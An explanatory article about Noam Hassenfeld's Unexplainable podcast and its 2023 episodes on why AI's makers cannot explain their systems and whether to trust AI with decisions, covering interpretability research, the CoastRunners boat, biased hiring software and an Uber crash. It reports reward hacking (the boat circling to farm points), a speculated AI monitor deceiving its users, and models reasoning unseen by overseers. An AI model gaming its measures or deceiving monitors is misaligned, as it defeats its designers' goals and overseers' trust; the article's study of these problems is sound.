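# Noam Hassenfeld, the Unexplainable podcast and its reporting on AI

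## From music and teaching to a science podcast, up to 2021

Noam Hassenfeld is an audio journalist and composer who hosts *Unexplainable*, a weekly podcast about questions scientists have not yet answered. He created the show with colleagues at Vox, an American news site that specializes in explainers, articles that give the background to news stories. Before that, he was one of the first reporters and producers on *Today, Explained*, Vox's daily news podcast.

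Hassenfeld belongs in an account of public views on AI because of The Black Box, a pair of Unexplainable episodes from July 2023 about why the people who build AI systems cannot explain how those systems work. He is not an AI researcher, and AI is one of many subjects on his show. But few people read research papers about AI, so they are more likely to learn from someone like Hassenfeld that its makers do not fully understand it. He came to the subject as an outsider and had to hold his listeners' attention, which he had practised for years, mostly on subjects far from computing.

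### Before Vox

Public information about Hassenfeld's early career comes mainly from a line or two at the end of short biographies. The fullest is from Aspen Ideas, the Aspen Institute's festival of public talks. According to that biography, before Vox he composed music for video games, taught third-grade science (to children of about eight or nine) and worked as a producer at Futuro Media Group, a nonprofit newsroom. The biography has no dates and doesn't make clear whether he composed or taught first.

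The podcast database Podchaser also lists a Harvard degree in comparative religion and music, some film composing and membership of a band called Three Thousand Rivers. Its entry cites no sources, so these details are less certain, but they do not conflict with the other biographies.

At Futuro he worked on *Latino USA*, a long-running public-radio show about Latino life in the United States, and *In the Thick*, a now-defunct podcast about politics and race that began in 2016. Hassenfeld was a founding member of the staff of *Today, Explained*, which began in February 2018, so he must have left Futuro by about the start of that year, and at least part of his time there fell in the previous two years.

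### Making Today, Explained

Sean Rameswaram co-created and hosted *Today, Explained*, where Hassenfeld worked as a reporter and producer. Rameswaram came from *More Perfect*, a series about the US Supreme Court from the makers of *Radiolab*, according to his WNYC Studios biography, *Sean Rameswaram*, which credits him with bringing personality and humour to a kind of podcast not known for either.

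The best description of how they worked comes from the Daily Bruin, the student newspaper at UCLA, where Rameswaram had studied. Mazzucato (2019) profiled Rameswaram in *Daily Vox podcast ‘Today, Explained’ brings deeper context to news stories* and also spoke to Hassenfeld, paraphrasing his remarks. A longer story began with a pitch from Rameswaram or one of the producers. The team then mapped out the story, chose guests to interview and traded ideas for the edit, including where to put clips of music.

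The time this took varied widely. For an episode on what happens to recycling, the team spent about a month on research and sent a reporter to an incinerator, because some of what people put out for recycling is burned. When Justice Anthony Kennedy announced his retirement from the Supreme Court, they had two or three hours.

Hassenfeld's example of an editing idea was an episode about William Taylor, the senior American diplomat in Ukraine, who had just testified in the impeachment inquiry into President Donald Trump. Short clips of Taylor Swift songs ran through the interview about him, as a play on his surname. A daily news show in the autumn of 2019 had to cover impeachment repeatedly, and listeners who had already heard a week of it needed a reason to stay for another twenty minutes. Irene Noguchi, the executive producer, told Mazzucato that the team also asked whether it could explain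 more than people would get from a glance at Twitter or a single article.

Hassenfeld enjoyed stories outside the breaking news and did not want to cover Trump or impeachment all the time, though he accepted that he was reporting on a historic period. Rameswaram described the Vox method as starting from a wish to understand the news rather than a show of expertise: "There's no shame in saying we don't have all the answers." Unexplainable later took both preferences much further. Today, Explained episodes started with an admission of ignorance, which an expert had usually cleared up by the end.

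Hassenfeld was also responsible for the show's occasional parody songs, some of which, including "2021", he wrote with Rameswaram. WNYC Studios mentions the songs in its short biography of Rameswaram, alongside the show's prizes for best news podcast at the Webby Awards, which honour work on the internet, and at the podcast industry's first Ambie Awards.

In the summer of 2020 Hassenfeld co-created the show's first spin-off, *Today, Explained to Kids*, a five-episode series in which reporters and children travelled to the magical Island of Explained. Webby Awards' *Today, Explained to Kids* (2021) records the series as a nominee for best limited series and credits Hassenfeld as host and producer and Byrd Pinkerton as co-host and producer. The audience was close in age to the pupils Hassenfeld had once taught. Pinkerton helped him start Unexplainable a few months later.

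### Starting from what nobody knows

At some point before that launch, Hassenfeld became Vox's senior producer of special projects, a job that Aspen Ideas describes as developing new podcasts. Unexplainable was presumably one of them, though no dated account of its development has turned up. Biographies from around the launch mention Today, Explained and then the new show, but not this job.

Webby Awards' *Unexplainable* (2024) lists Hassenfeld as host and co-creator, and Pinkerton and Brian Resnick as senior producers and co-creators. Pinkerton had worked at NPR, the public-radio network, before Vox. Resnick was a science journalist, and the credits for the previous year's awards give his title as science and health editor. Meradith Hoddinott, listed in 2024 as supervising producer, is not credited as a creator. Neither is Rameswaram, although as creative director of Vox's audio department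 he helped carry the style of *Today, Explained* over to new programmes, including *Unexplainable*, whose title echoes the earlier show's.

The show began on 10 March 2021, the date given in Podcast Business Journal's *NEW* (2021), a trade notice that appeared just before the launch with a link to a trailer. Pod Engine's *Unexplainable*, a directory entry drawn from the podcast's feed, has a first item dated 19 February 2021. That item is probably the trailer, because it came out on a Friday, while new episodes then came out on Wednesdays, and 10 March was a Wednesday.

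According to Podcast Business Journal, Hassenfeld would introduce an unanswered question each week and explain why it mattered, what people were doing to answer it, and how an answer might change our understanding of the world. Experts and Vox reporters joined him to work through it. *Vox's Unexplainable Podcast* (2021), an early review by Podcast Reports, quoted his remark that the show is not about the answers: "It's about the questions."

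### Dark matter, the first episode

The opening episode was about dark matter, the invisible material that seems to make up most of the matter in the universe. The team came back to the subject several times. There was also an hour-long version for public radio, which the Cincinnati station WVXU scheduled for noon on 31 December 2021. According to the station's listing, WVXU's *Unexplainable*, the story starts with the first hint of something strange in distant galaxies, follows the search up to modern research, and raises the question of whether the searchers are "chasing a ghost".

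Stars far from the centre of a galaxy orbit faster than its visible matter would lead one to expect. Gravity holds a star in a circular orbit, and the star's speed depends on how much mass lies inside that orbit. In the simplest case the speed is v = √(GM/r), where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass inside the orbit and r the distance from the centre. Most of a galaxy's light comes from near its middle. If most of its mass were there too, M would hardly grow farther out, and the outer stars would move more slowly than the inner ones, just as Neptune orbits the Sun more slowly than the Earth does. Astronomers found that the speeds barely drop at all. For v to stay level as r increases, M has to keep growing in proportion to r, well past the point where the visible stars thin out. Either something unseen supplies the extra mass, or gravity behaves differently on that scale.

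Dark matter is a good story for this format because it is clear what physicists know and what they don't. They can work out how much dark matter a galaxy needs and roughly where it must be. They do not know what it is, and years of searching with sensitive detectors had not found any. The reviewer at Podcast Reports missed this distinction and told readers that dark matter is made of particles, as if that were settled. Most physicists do expect particles of some kind, but no one had shown this, and the episode was about that open question.

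Vox later combined two dark-matter episodes into one, *The building blocks of the universe*. In the description, Vox promises a new clue from "an extremely tiny dancer", probably the muon, a short-lived and heavier relative of the electron. In April 2021 physicists at Fermilab near Chicago reported that muons wobble in a magnetic field slightly faster than theory predicted, which could have been a sign of unknown particles. Improved calculations have since closed most of the gap. A show about open questions takes this risk every week, because an episode stays available even though the clue that made it exciting may be explained away within a few years.

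Hassenfeld also wrote the music, and a later script gives an idea of how he and his colleagues use it. Beatie Wolfe's *Vox Unexplainable on Beatie, Brian & Bob* (2026) reproduces part of an episode about Bob Wilson, who with Arno Penzias discovered the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Hassenfeld begins by admitting how starstruck he was before the interview. Wilson then talks, deadpan, about having found the first direct evidence of the Big Bang. The script calls for music only after that, with a cue titled "Full of Life". Hassenfeld then describes the fifty-foot, horn-shaped antenna that Wilson used and the fuzz it picked up, and the script calls for the sound of the fuzz.

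The music plays behind Wilson's understatement, where it can add the grandeur that Wilson leaves out, and the sound effect lets people hear what is being discussed instead of relying on a description. The script dates from five years after the launch, and the earliest episodes may have been rougher, but it resembles what the Today, Explained team was doing with Taylor Swift in 2019, with more awe and fewer jokes. Music of this kind also influences how listeners feel about a claim before they have had time to weigh it, which matters more when the subject is frightening than when it is the Big Bang.

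### The early run and its reception

By June 2021, according to Podcast Reports, the show had covered subjects including how the nose works, what goes on inside the Earth, ball lightning, clouds and climate change, the lack of rigour in many psychology studies and, in two episodes, long Covid.

Scientists are ignorant about these things for different reasons. Nobody can visit the Earth's core, since the deepest hole ever drilled goes down about twelve kilometres and the centre is more than six thousand kilometres away. Ball lightning, a glowing sphere that people report seeing in thunderstorms, is too rare and brief to study at will. Long Covid was about a year old, and more time and money could be expected to help. In psychology, researchers had believed they knew things, then found that many of the studies behind those beliefs were weak. Listeners shouldn't draw the same lesson from all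 of these cases, so how well an episode served them depended a good deal on whether it made clear why scientists didn't know.

An ordinary explainer can make a subject sound more settled than it is. Needing a new mystery every week gives producers an incentive to make it sound less settled, by dwelling on what is unknown and hurrying past the large body of knowledge around it. Hassenfeld's guests partly guarded against this, since people who work on a problem tend to know exactly which parts of it are unsolved.

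In its review, Podcast Reports praised Hassenfeld's earnestness, ear for irony and dry wit, and thought a programme about the limits of knowledge was well timed in a year of loud, confident denial about Covid and vaccines. This was only one blog, but wider attention followed. The show aired on broadcast radio through a partnership with American Public Media. In June 2022 the New England television channel NECN interviewed Hassenfeld about the show and questions such as why people dream, in *Listen to This* (2022). According to the Aspen Ideas biography, the only source for this, The New York Times chose the podcast as one of its best of 2022. The show's two Webby Awards are easier to confirm, since Webby Awards' *Unexplainable* (2023) records both. They were in the science and education category and were announced in spring 2023, a few months before Hassenfeld released his episodes on AI.

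## The July 2023 episode on why AI's makers cannot explain it

Hassenfeld first covered AI mostly as a tool that scientists used to study other mysteries. At the Aspen Institute's festival, he spoke with Karen Bakker, a Canadian researcher who wrote about using AI to decode animal sounds. Bakker's book on the subject, *The Sounds of Life*, came out in October 2022, and Bakker died in August 2023, so the session was probably in June 2023, a few weeks before The Black Box. In this kind of research, a program might sort thousands of bat calls by caller and situation, and biologists try to work out what the bats are communicating without needing to ask much about the program.

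After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, millions of people were using it to write essays and computer code, while researchers who built similar systems admitted that they could not explain how those systems did it. Unexplainable covers open questions of this kind, but this one was unusual. Researchers can inspect every part of an AI system and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which they cannot do with the Earth's core or ball lightning.

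### Two guests and an article

"Even AI's creators don't understand it" came out on 12 July 2023. Hassenfeld's main guest was Sam Bowman, then a professor at New York University and a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Bowman had already discussed similar topics in June on another podcast, Pushkin's *The Mystery at the Heart of ChatGPT* (2023), and in the paper "Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models". The other guest was Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter who appeared in both Black Box episodes.

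Hassenfeld also turned the conversation with Bowman into a Vox article, *Even the scientists who build AI can’t tell you how it works*. In it, Bowman says that anyone who looks inside ChatGPT will see "millions of numbers flipping around a few hundred times a second" and that researchers have no idea what any of it means. ArnoldIT's *When Wizards Flail* (2023), a sardonic blog post about the article, highlighted the related worry that engineers can nudge these systems but cannot reliably steer them. Hassenfeld himself apparently concluded that, with so much unknown, the range of good and bad possibilities must be wide.

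The two episodes contain three claims that are easy to confuse: researchers cannot explain why a system gave a particular answer, they cannot predict what a new system will be able to do, and they may never fully understand these systems. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others, and the evidence since 2023 has affected them differently.

### How training works

ChatGPT runs on a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts the total through a simple function. The neuron's output is a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a fixed offset, and f might be a function that turns negative totals into zero. Neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer become inputs to the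 next. Language models also have parts that carry information from one word to another, which also do arithmetic. The AI researcher David Bau told the political writer Yascha Mounk that all a neural network does is compute a bunch of numbers.

The weights start out random. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network gives a probability for every word that might come next. The program takes the probability p that the network gave to the word that did come next, and scores the error as L = −ln p. The error is about 2.3 if that word got a probability of 10 per cent, and about 0.7 if it got 50 per cent. The program uses calculus to find whether raising each weight slightly would increase or reduce the error. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, replacing w with w − η(∂L/∂w), where η sets the size of the step.

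Months of this produce what Bowman called "a really fancy autocomplete tool". To make it behave like an assistant, engineers have people chat with it and rate its answers. Further training then makes whole responses more or less likely depending on whether people liked them.

Engineers choose the training text, the layout of the network and the measure of error, but they don't decide what any particular weight is for. Bowman compared the result to a tree that a gardener can clip into shape without understanding its biology. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, made a similar comparison to a tomato plant in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025).

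Older programs such as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, were different because their makers had written the method themselves. Deep Blue could evaluate 200 million positions a second. According to OODA Loop's *We Don't Really Know How A.I. Works. That's a Problem*, it simulated positions up to 12 moves ahead and gave each one a value. A programmer could point to the code that did this. In a passage that Lawler and Patel (2023) reproduced on The Verge, Bowman said no one could describe a neural network in terms of moves or strategy in this way: "We don't have the concepts that map onto these neurons."

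### AlphaGo's strange move

The first episode also covered AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo learned from records of human games and then from playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

In the second game, which AlphaGo won, its 37th move was so unusual that a commentator took it for a mistake. Lee left the room and needed nearly fifteen minutes to reply. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo earlier, said it was not a human move and later called it beautiful, according to Founding Fuel's *As machines become more intelligent they also become unpredictable*.

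DeepMind's engineers did have some information about the move. The network had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000, but AlphaGo's search through possible continuations had still rated it highly. But the engineers couldn't extract the sort of reason a Go teacher would give a pupil.

In the second episode, Piper said that AI will sometimes come up with a brilliant Go move that no master would have thought of, according to the transcript in Podchaser's *The Black Box* (2023). That is a good reason to want such a system, but when AlphaGo made its brilliant move, people watching had no way to tell it from a blunder. In the fourth game, after an inspired move by Lee, AlphaGo played several moves that looked just as odd but were bad, and it lost. In Go, people can at least use the final score to judge such moves.

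### The objection that every step is known

Many people with some technical knowledge find talk of mystery silly. A writer for Mises Wire, a libertarian site, argued that machine-learning models "are not a black box", since their makers know exactly which numbers the computer multiplies and adds. Even the apparent randomness in a chatbot's choice of words comes from a predictable procedure. Someone with all the weights and enough paper could work out any answer by hand. An expert in a 2025 news-agency story carried by Space Daily made the point more mildly, saying that everything inside the model is known and the task is to find the right way to examine it.

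The facts here are correct. A few months after Hassenfeld's episodes, researchers at Anthropic acknowledged in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* that they understood a trained network's mathematical operations exactly, but not why those operations lead to the behaviour people see.

The disagreement is over what counts as an explanation. Suppose a chatbot gets a legal question wrong. Repeating the arithmetic from a full record would reproduce the mistake. But a lawyer couldn't use that record to learn whether rewording the question would have helped, or which other questions will go wrong in the same way, unless someone ran the system again on each of them. A useful explanation would be much shorter than the calculation and would cover cases nobody has tried. Bowman was saying that researchers lacked this kind of explanation, and they still lack it even if they can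 see all the arithmetic. That access does make a neural network easier to study than a brain, because researchers can record every neuron, switch any of them off and run the same sentence again.

Another objection was that researchers had already solved the problem. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed this in a public statement, and Martin Casado, one of its partners, repeated it at a US Senate forum. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Casado later admitted when pressed that it wasn't true, and the programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, said he "hadn't proofread" it. That website belongs to campaigners against advanced AI, who have a stake in the story. But the AI companies themselves agreed with Bowman. In April 2025, according to ABS-CBN's *Inner workings of AI an enigma*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario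 Amodei, wrote that outsiders are often startled to learn how little the field understands its "own AI creations". Two months later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) found that none of the AI companies disputed this.

A fairer complaint is about tone. In The American Mind's *Demystifying AI*, a researcher in speech and language AI agreed that the field has plenty of open questions but objected to journalists who present them as a Frankenstein story. Hassenfeld partly avoids this by conceding, in the second episode, that engineers often don't fully understand their inventions at first. He says the trouble with AI is that researchers often can't predict or steer the results.

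### Explaining a particular answer

In 2023 researchers could say little about what individual neurons in a language model did. Anthropic's researchers scored neurons in a small model from 0 to 14 for how well a person could interpret them, and the median score was 0. A project at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. Many neurons seemed to have several unrelated functions. A famous neuron in an image-recognition model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

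The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to use the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers who accepted this usually trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and then studied its output instead of the original neurons.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that the field, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence. Cammarata had started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats these two directions, or poles, separately. In an open model called Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles seem to have one main job, about 7 per cent seem to have two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

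Much of the apparent mess comes from the way neurons develop during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its jobs were unrelated. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

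Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme, reached a similar view by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in an open Llama model activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented something related to the fact.

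So Bowman's remark that researchers lack concepts to match the neurons is out of date, at least for the open models they have studied closely. Explaining an answer takes more than a list of what each neuron does, because each answer depends on how a great many neurons combine. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that switching off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. That is a big simplification, but it still leaves hundreds of active neurons in each layer for each word.

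Their written descriptions of neurons were good but incomplete. Given a description, another AI model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When the team replaced a neuron with a simulation based on its description, the simulation undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. Such small errors could add up across thousands of neurons.

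Researchers have traced some answers from beginning to end. Anthropic's Josh Batson described one case to Lawfare, in which a Claude model wrote rhyming verse. The team found that the model had settled on a rhyme such as "rabbit" before it started the line. When they suppressed that word inside the network, the model wrote a line with a different ending. This test gives much better evidence of how the model writes poetry than asking it does. The team estimated, though, that the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

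Arora, Wu and colleagues have since shown in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that researchers can trace such chains through ordinary neurons without first training a second network. This makes the work easier, but someone who gets a strange answer from a chatbot still cannot expect its maker to explain it completely.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether readable neurons are useful in practice. Neurons chosen for the task usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but less well than tools trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model.

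### Predicting what a new model will do

Hassenfeld says in the second episode that researchers discovered many of ChatGPT's abilities only after its release. Bowman's paper has a more precise version of the claim, which is that developers can predict quite well how much a model will improve overall as they spend more on training, but not which particular abilities it will gain.

A model's overall error falls along a fairly smooth curve as training uses more computing, roughly L = L₀ + aC^(−b). L is the error, C is the amount of computing used in training, L₀ is the error that no amount of computing would remove, and a and b are constants that engineers estimate from small models. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final error from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing. But an error score for guessing the next word doesn't show whether the model can pass a bar exam.

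Simple arithmetic accounts for some of the surprises. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 70 per cent of the time, it finishes the task about 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent a step, it finishes about 60 per cent of the time. Steady progress on the steps looks like a sudden new ability to anyone who checks only the final result. This helps explain the jump afterwards, but a developer would have to know the steps and measure the model's success at them in advance to forecast it.

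The neuron research has helped less with predicting new abilities, because it starts with a model that is already trained. Cammarata did find a pattern across image networks of different sizes. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. Patterns like this might one day contribute to a theory of new abilities, but they are far from enough to forecast what next year's model will be able to do.

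testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to the Goodfire work, points out that the founders of this research wanted to anticipate problems in future models as well as explain existing ones. They had noticed that users and developers were still discovering what large models could do years after training. The post also notes that outsiders cannot tell whether Goodfire's methods work on the leading companies' private models.

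This claim has aged best of the three, though those companies still learn a good deal about their models by testing them. Jack Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also writes that Anthropic needs interpretability to anticipate the effects of training.

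### Whether anyone will ever fully understand it

Sigal Samuel, a Vox writer on AI and ethics, says in the second episode of the series that AI systems are powerful partly because they are so complex, so a lack of interpretability may be almost inherent in systems much more powerful than a human brain.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata based on tests of 23 open models, gives some support for this. It measured how many neurons a model must keep for each word to limit the rise in its error to 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from about 38 to about 22 per cent. But the largest Gemma still needed around twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, because it has so many more. Even if each neuron is readable, a larger model may need a much longer explanation.

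Cammarata, however, has an example of a network that is useful without being incomprehensible. After some ordinary improvements to the design of InceptionV1, an older image network, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, where almost none had been before. Cammarata calls it the first non-trivial network that "I feel I mostly understand", though it is tiny by current standards.

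The length of an explanation also matters less if people don't have to write it. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to experiment on neurons and describe them. With enough agents, researchers could end up with accurate descriptions of every neuron in a large model, but more than anyone has time to read. Whether that would count as understanding depends on whether someone could query the descriptions and check the answers.

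Two of the best-known teams have stopped treating full understanding as their main goal. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and six others, announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could measure. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic a year later, less than two weeks after Shone and Dunlap published their encouraging results.

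Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency than despair. Anthropic needs to investigate why its models have misbehaved, including in cyberattacks on real systems, and to catch such behaviour as it happens. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so staff who read only the written reasoning may miss problems visible in the neurons.

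## The July 2023 episode on trusting AI with decisions

Hassenfeld opens "In AI we trust?", released on 19 July 2023, with AI villains from films. He had just seen the latest *Mission: Impossible*, in which the enemy is a sentient AI, and he lists older examples such as HAL and the Terminator. He then says that AI does not have to be superintelligent to be dangerous. According to him, many researchers lose sleep over something likelier and maybe stranger, which he explains with the story of a little boat.

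### The boat in the lagoon

In 2016 OpenAI was training programs to play video games by reinforcement learning, in which a program, or agent, learns by trial and error to favour actions that bring more reward. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, left an agent practising a boat-racing game called CoastRunners and expected it to learn to complete the course. According to the machine-made transcript on Podchaser, which misspells Amodei's name and several others, he later told a think-tank audience that he found the boat circling in an isolated lagoon, on fire and crashing into other boats, while its score went up.

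OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which Amodei wrote with Jack Clark, confirms the story. CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the route, but none for progress around the course. The agent learned to circle in the lagoon, timing its circles to hit three targets each time they reappeared. On average it scored 20 per cent more than human players. Hassenfeld says this happened "a couple years ago", but it was more than six, so researchers knew about the problem well before ChatGPT.

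Reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that earns the most total reward, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. Finishing the race added no reward, so training did not favour finishing.

DeepMind (2020) used the boat to illustrate a risk of reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal. These rewards can change which strategy is best unless moving from position s to position s′ earns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ could measure how far along the course the boat is. With γ close to 1, the boat would then lose by going backwards almost exactly what it gained by going forwards, so a full circle would earn about zero, whereas in CoastRunners every circle earned the reward for three more targets.

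Hassenfeld uses the boat to define the alignment problem, which is that an AI's solution to a problem isn't always aligned with its designers' values. The boat is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. The alignment problem is broader, because even with a perfect measure, a network might do well in training for the wrong reasons and then behave badly in a new situation.

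Hassenfeld blames this more on people's expectations than on the AI, and compares using AI to making a wish with a "super literal genie". Amodei says the boat's solution was fine as an answer to a mathematical problem, but nobody would want a passenger ferry to behave that way.

### Hiring, driving, photos and drones

Hassenfeld's first example from outside games is a hiring tool that Amazon began building in 2014. Dastin (2018) reported in the Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that engineers had trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and favoured verbs such as "executed" that were more common on male engineers' CVs.

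Hassenfeld says Amazon only tested the tool and never used it in the real world. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. But Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations when hiring, though they never relied on them alone, and Amazon didn't dispute this. Hassenfeld also leaves out that the tool often recommended unqualified people and that its results were almost random. Listeners might wrongly assume it was good at finding engineers apart from its bias against women.

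Hassenfeld then says that Uber didn't include jaywalkers in the training data for its self-driving cars, and that one of the cars killed a pedestrian. The pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. His wording may come from news stories such as WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, which quoted federal investigators saying that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". That quote is about the system's design rather than its training data, and the National Transportation Safety Board's full report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a more complicated failure.

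The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software changed its classification of her several times, first from a vehicle to an unknown object and later to a bicycle. It predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but Uber's engineers had designed it to discard those positions whenever the classification changed. So the software kept treating Herzberg, who was walking across the road, as standing still or travelling along the next lane.

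The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was going 43 miles an hour, or about 19.3 metres a second. The distance a car needs to stop is at least v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, so the car needed about 27 metres to stop and had about 23. The software then delayed braking for another second as a precaution against false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking and was relying on the person in the driver's seat to step in.

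The operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named this as the probable cause of the crash and criticized Uber for doing too little about "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Hassenfeld presents the death as an example of bad training data, but it is much better evidence for his later point about people relying on AI uncritically.

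In a simpler case, Google Photos' image recognition labelled two Black people as gorillas, a mistake that became public in 2015. Hassenfeld reports that some former Google employees think the company may not have included enough Black people in its training pictures, and he presents this only as a possibility.

He is less careful about Libya. He says that in 2021 a UN panel "determined" that an autonomous Turkish drone may have killed soldiers without a human controlling it or ordering it to fire. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case prepared by Rešlová in a Red Cross casebook on the law of war, contains the panel's text. The panel wrote that drones or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces in 2020. It said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but left unclear whether any had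 done so on that occasion. It mentions "significant casualties" in a passage about losses of air-defence systems.

Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer denied the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya. One weapons researcher quoted in the casebook thought the panel heavily implied that machine learning was involved, while another said nobody necessarily knew. Outsiders may never find out whether a person was flying the Kargu-2, because it looks the same either way. Hassenfeld's "may have killed" is defensible, but the panel did not establish that the weapons had killed anyone.

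### Bad data and bad goals

Hassenfeld compares Amazon's mistake to OpenAI's, since each company overlooked a flaw in how it measured success. The comparison is useful, but biased data and reward hacking are different faults. A more skilful boat agent would have circled the lagoon even more efficiently, because the score rewarded the wrong thing. Google's software had the right goal, labelling pictures correctly, and a better range of photos would have made it more accurate.

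Amazon's tool had some of both problems. In *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman pointed out that a program that looks for CVs similar to the ones in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce. More CVs from the same ten years would only have made it better at this. Amazon needed different data and a better idea of what counted as a good candidate.

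The distinction matters because fixing one fault can cause the other. One of OpenAI's suggestions for the boat was to have the agent imitate human players, almost all of whom try to finish the race. But Amazon's tool also learned from a human record, which is how it picked up a preference for men.

### Why institutions use it anyway

Piper's first explanation for why companies hand decisions to AI is that it is cheap. Software can screen thousands of applicants, set salaries and choose whom to fire for much less than it costs to pay people to consider each case. Some companies may know that the software could go badly wrong and decide the saving is worth the risk. Hassenfeld adds that investors were subsidizing systems like ChatGPT, so the low price might not last.

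The second is competition, because a company that pays people to make decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't. Piper imagines huge firms run almost entirely by AI. Armies have a similar fear, she says, since nobody wants to be "still fighting on horses when someone else has invented fighting with guns". Even people who distrust AI feel this pressure, because they can't be sure their rivals will hold back.

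Hassenfeld himself introduces the last reason, that AI may solve problems people can't. He mentions Google's program for predicting protein structures, and research for the US Defense Department on AI that could help soldiers decide which wounded to treat first. In a clip from another show, the cybersecurity expert Matt Devost suggests that intelligence analysts could ask an AI how their assessments are wrong. This use is fairly safe because the analyst still makes the judgement.

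Piper worries that after AI has given good advice for a while, people will start to follow it even when it seems wrong, assuming the AI has found something they missed. AlphaGo's strange winning move could encourage that assumption. But if people reject every suggestion they don't understand, they lose the new ideas that made AI attractive.

Sometimes they can avoid this by testing the result. A laboratory can check a predicted protein structure before anyone takes a drug based on it. But an employer can't easily find out how the people it rejected would have done, and an army can't undo a strike that turns out to be a mistake.

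### What to do about it

Sigal Samuel says it is "sort of unclear" what to do, then discusses several possibilities with Hassenfeld. One is interpretability, though she suspects that powerful AI may be too complex for people to understand. Another is to have AI systems monitor other AI systems and alert people to erratic behaviour. Samuel calls this a little circular, because the monitor might deceive its users in the same way as the system it monitors.

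Samuel is more hopeful about regulation. The European Union was working on a law, first proposed in 2021, that would make companies show that AI products for high-risk uses were safe. She compares this with medicines, which American companies can't sell without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Hassenfeld objects that the FDA has agreed-upon tests, while AI researchers often don't know what a system can do until the public is using it.

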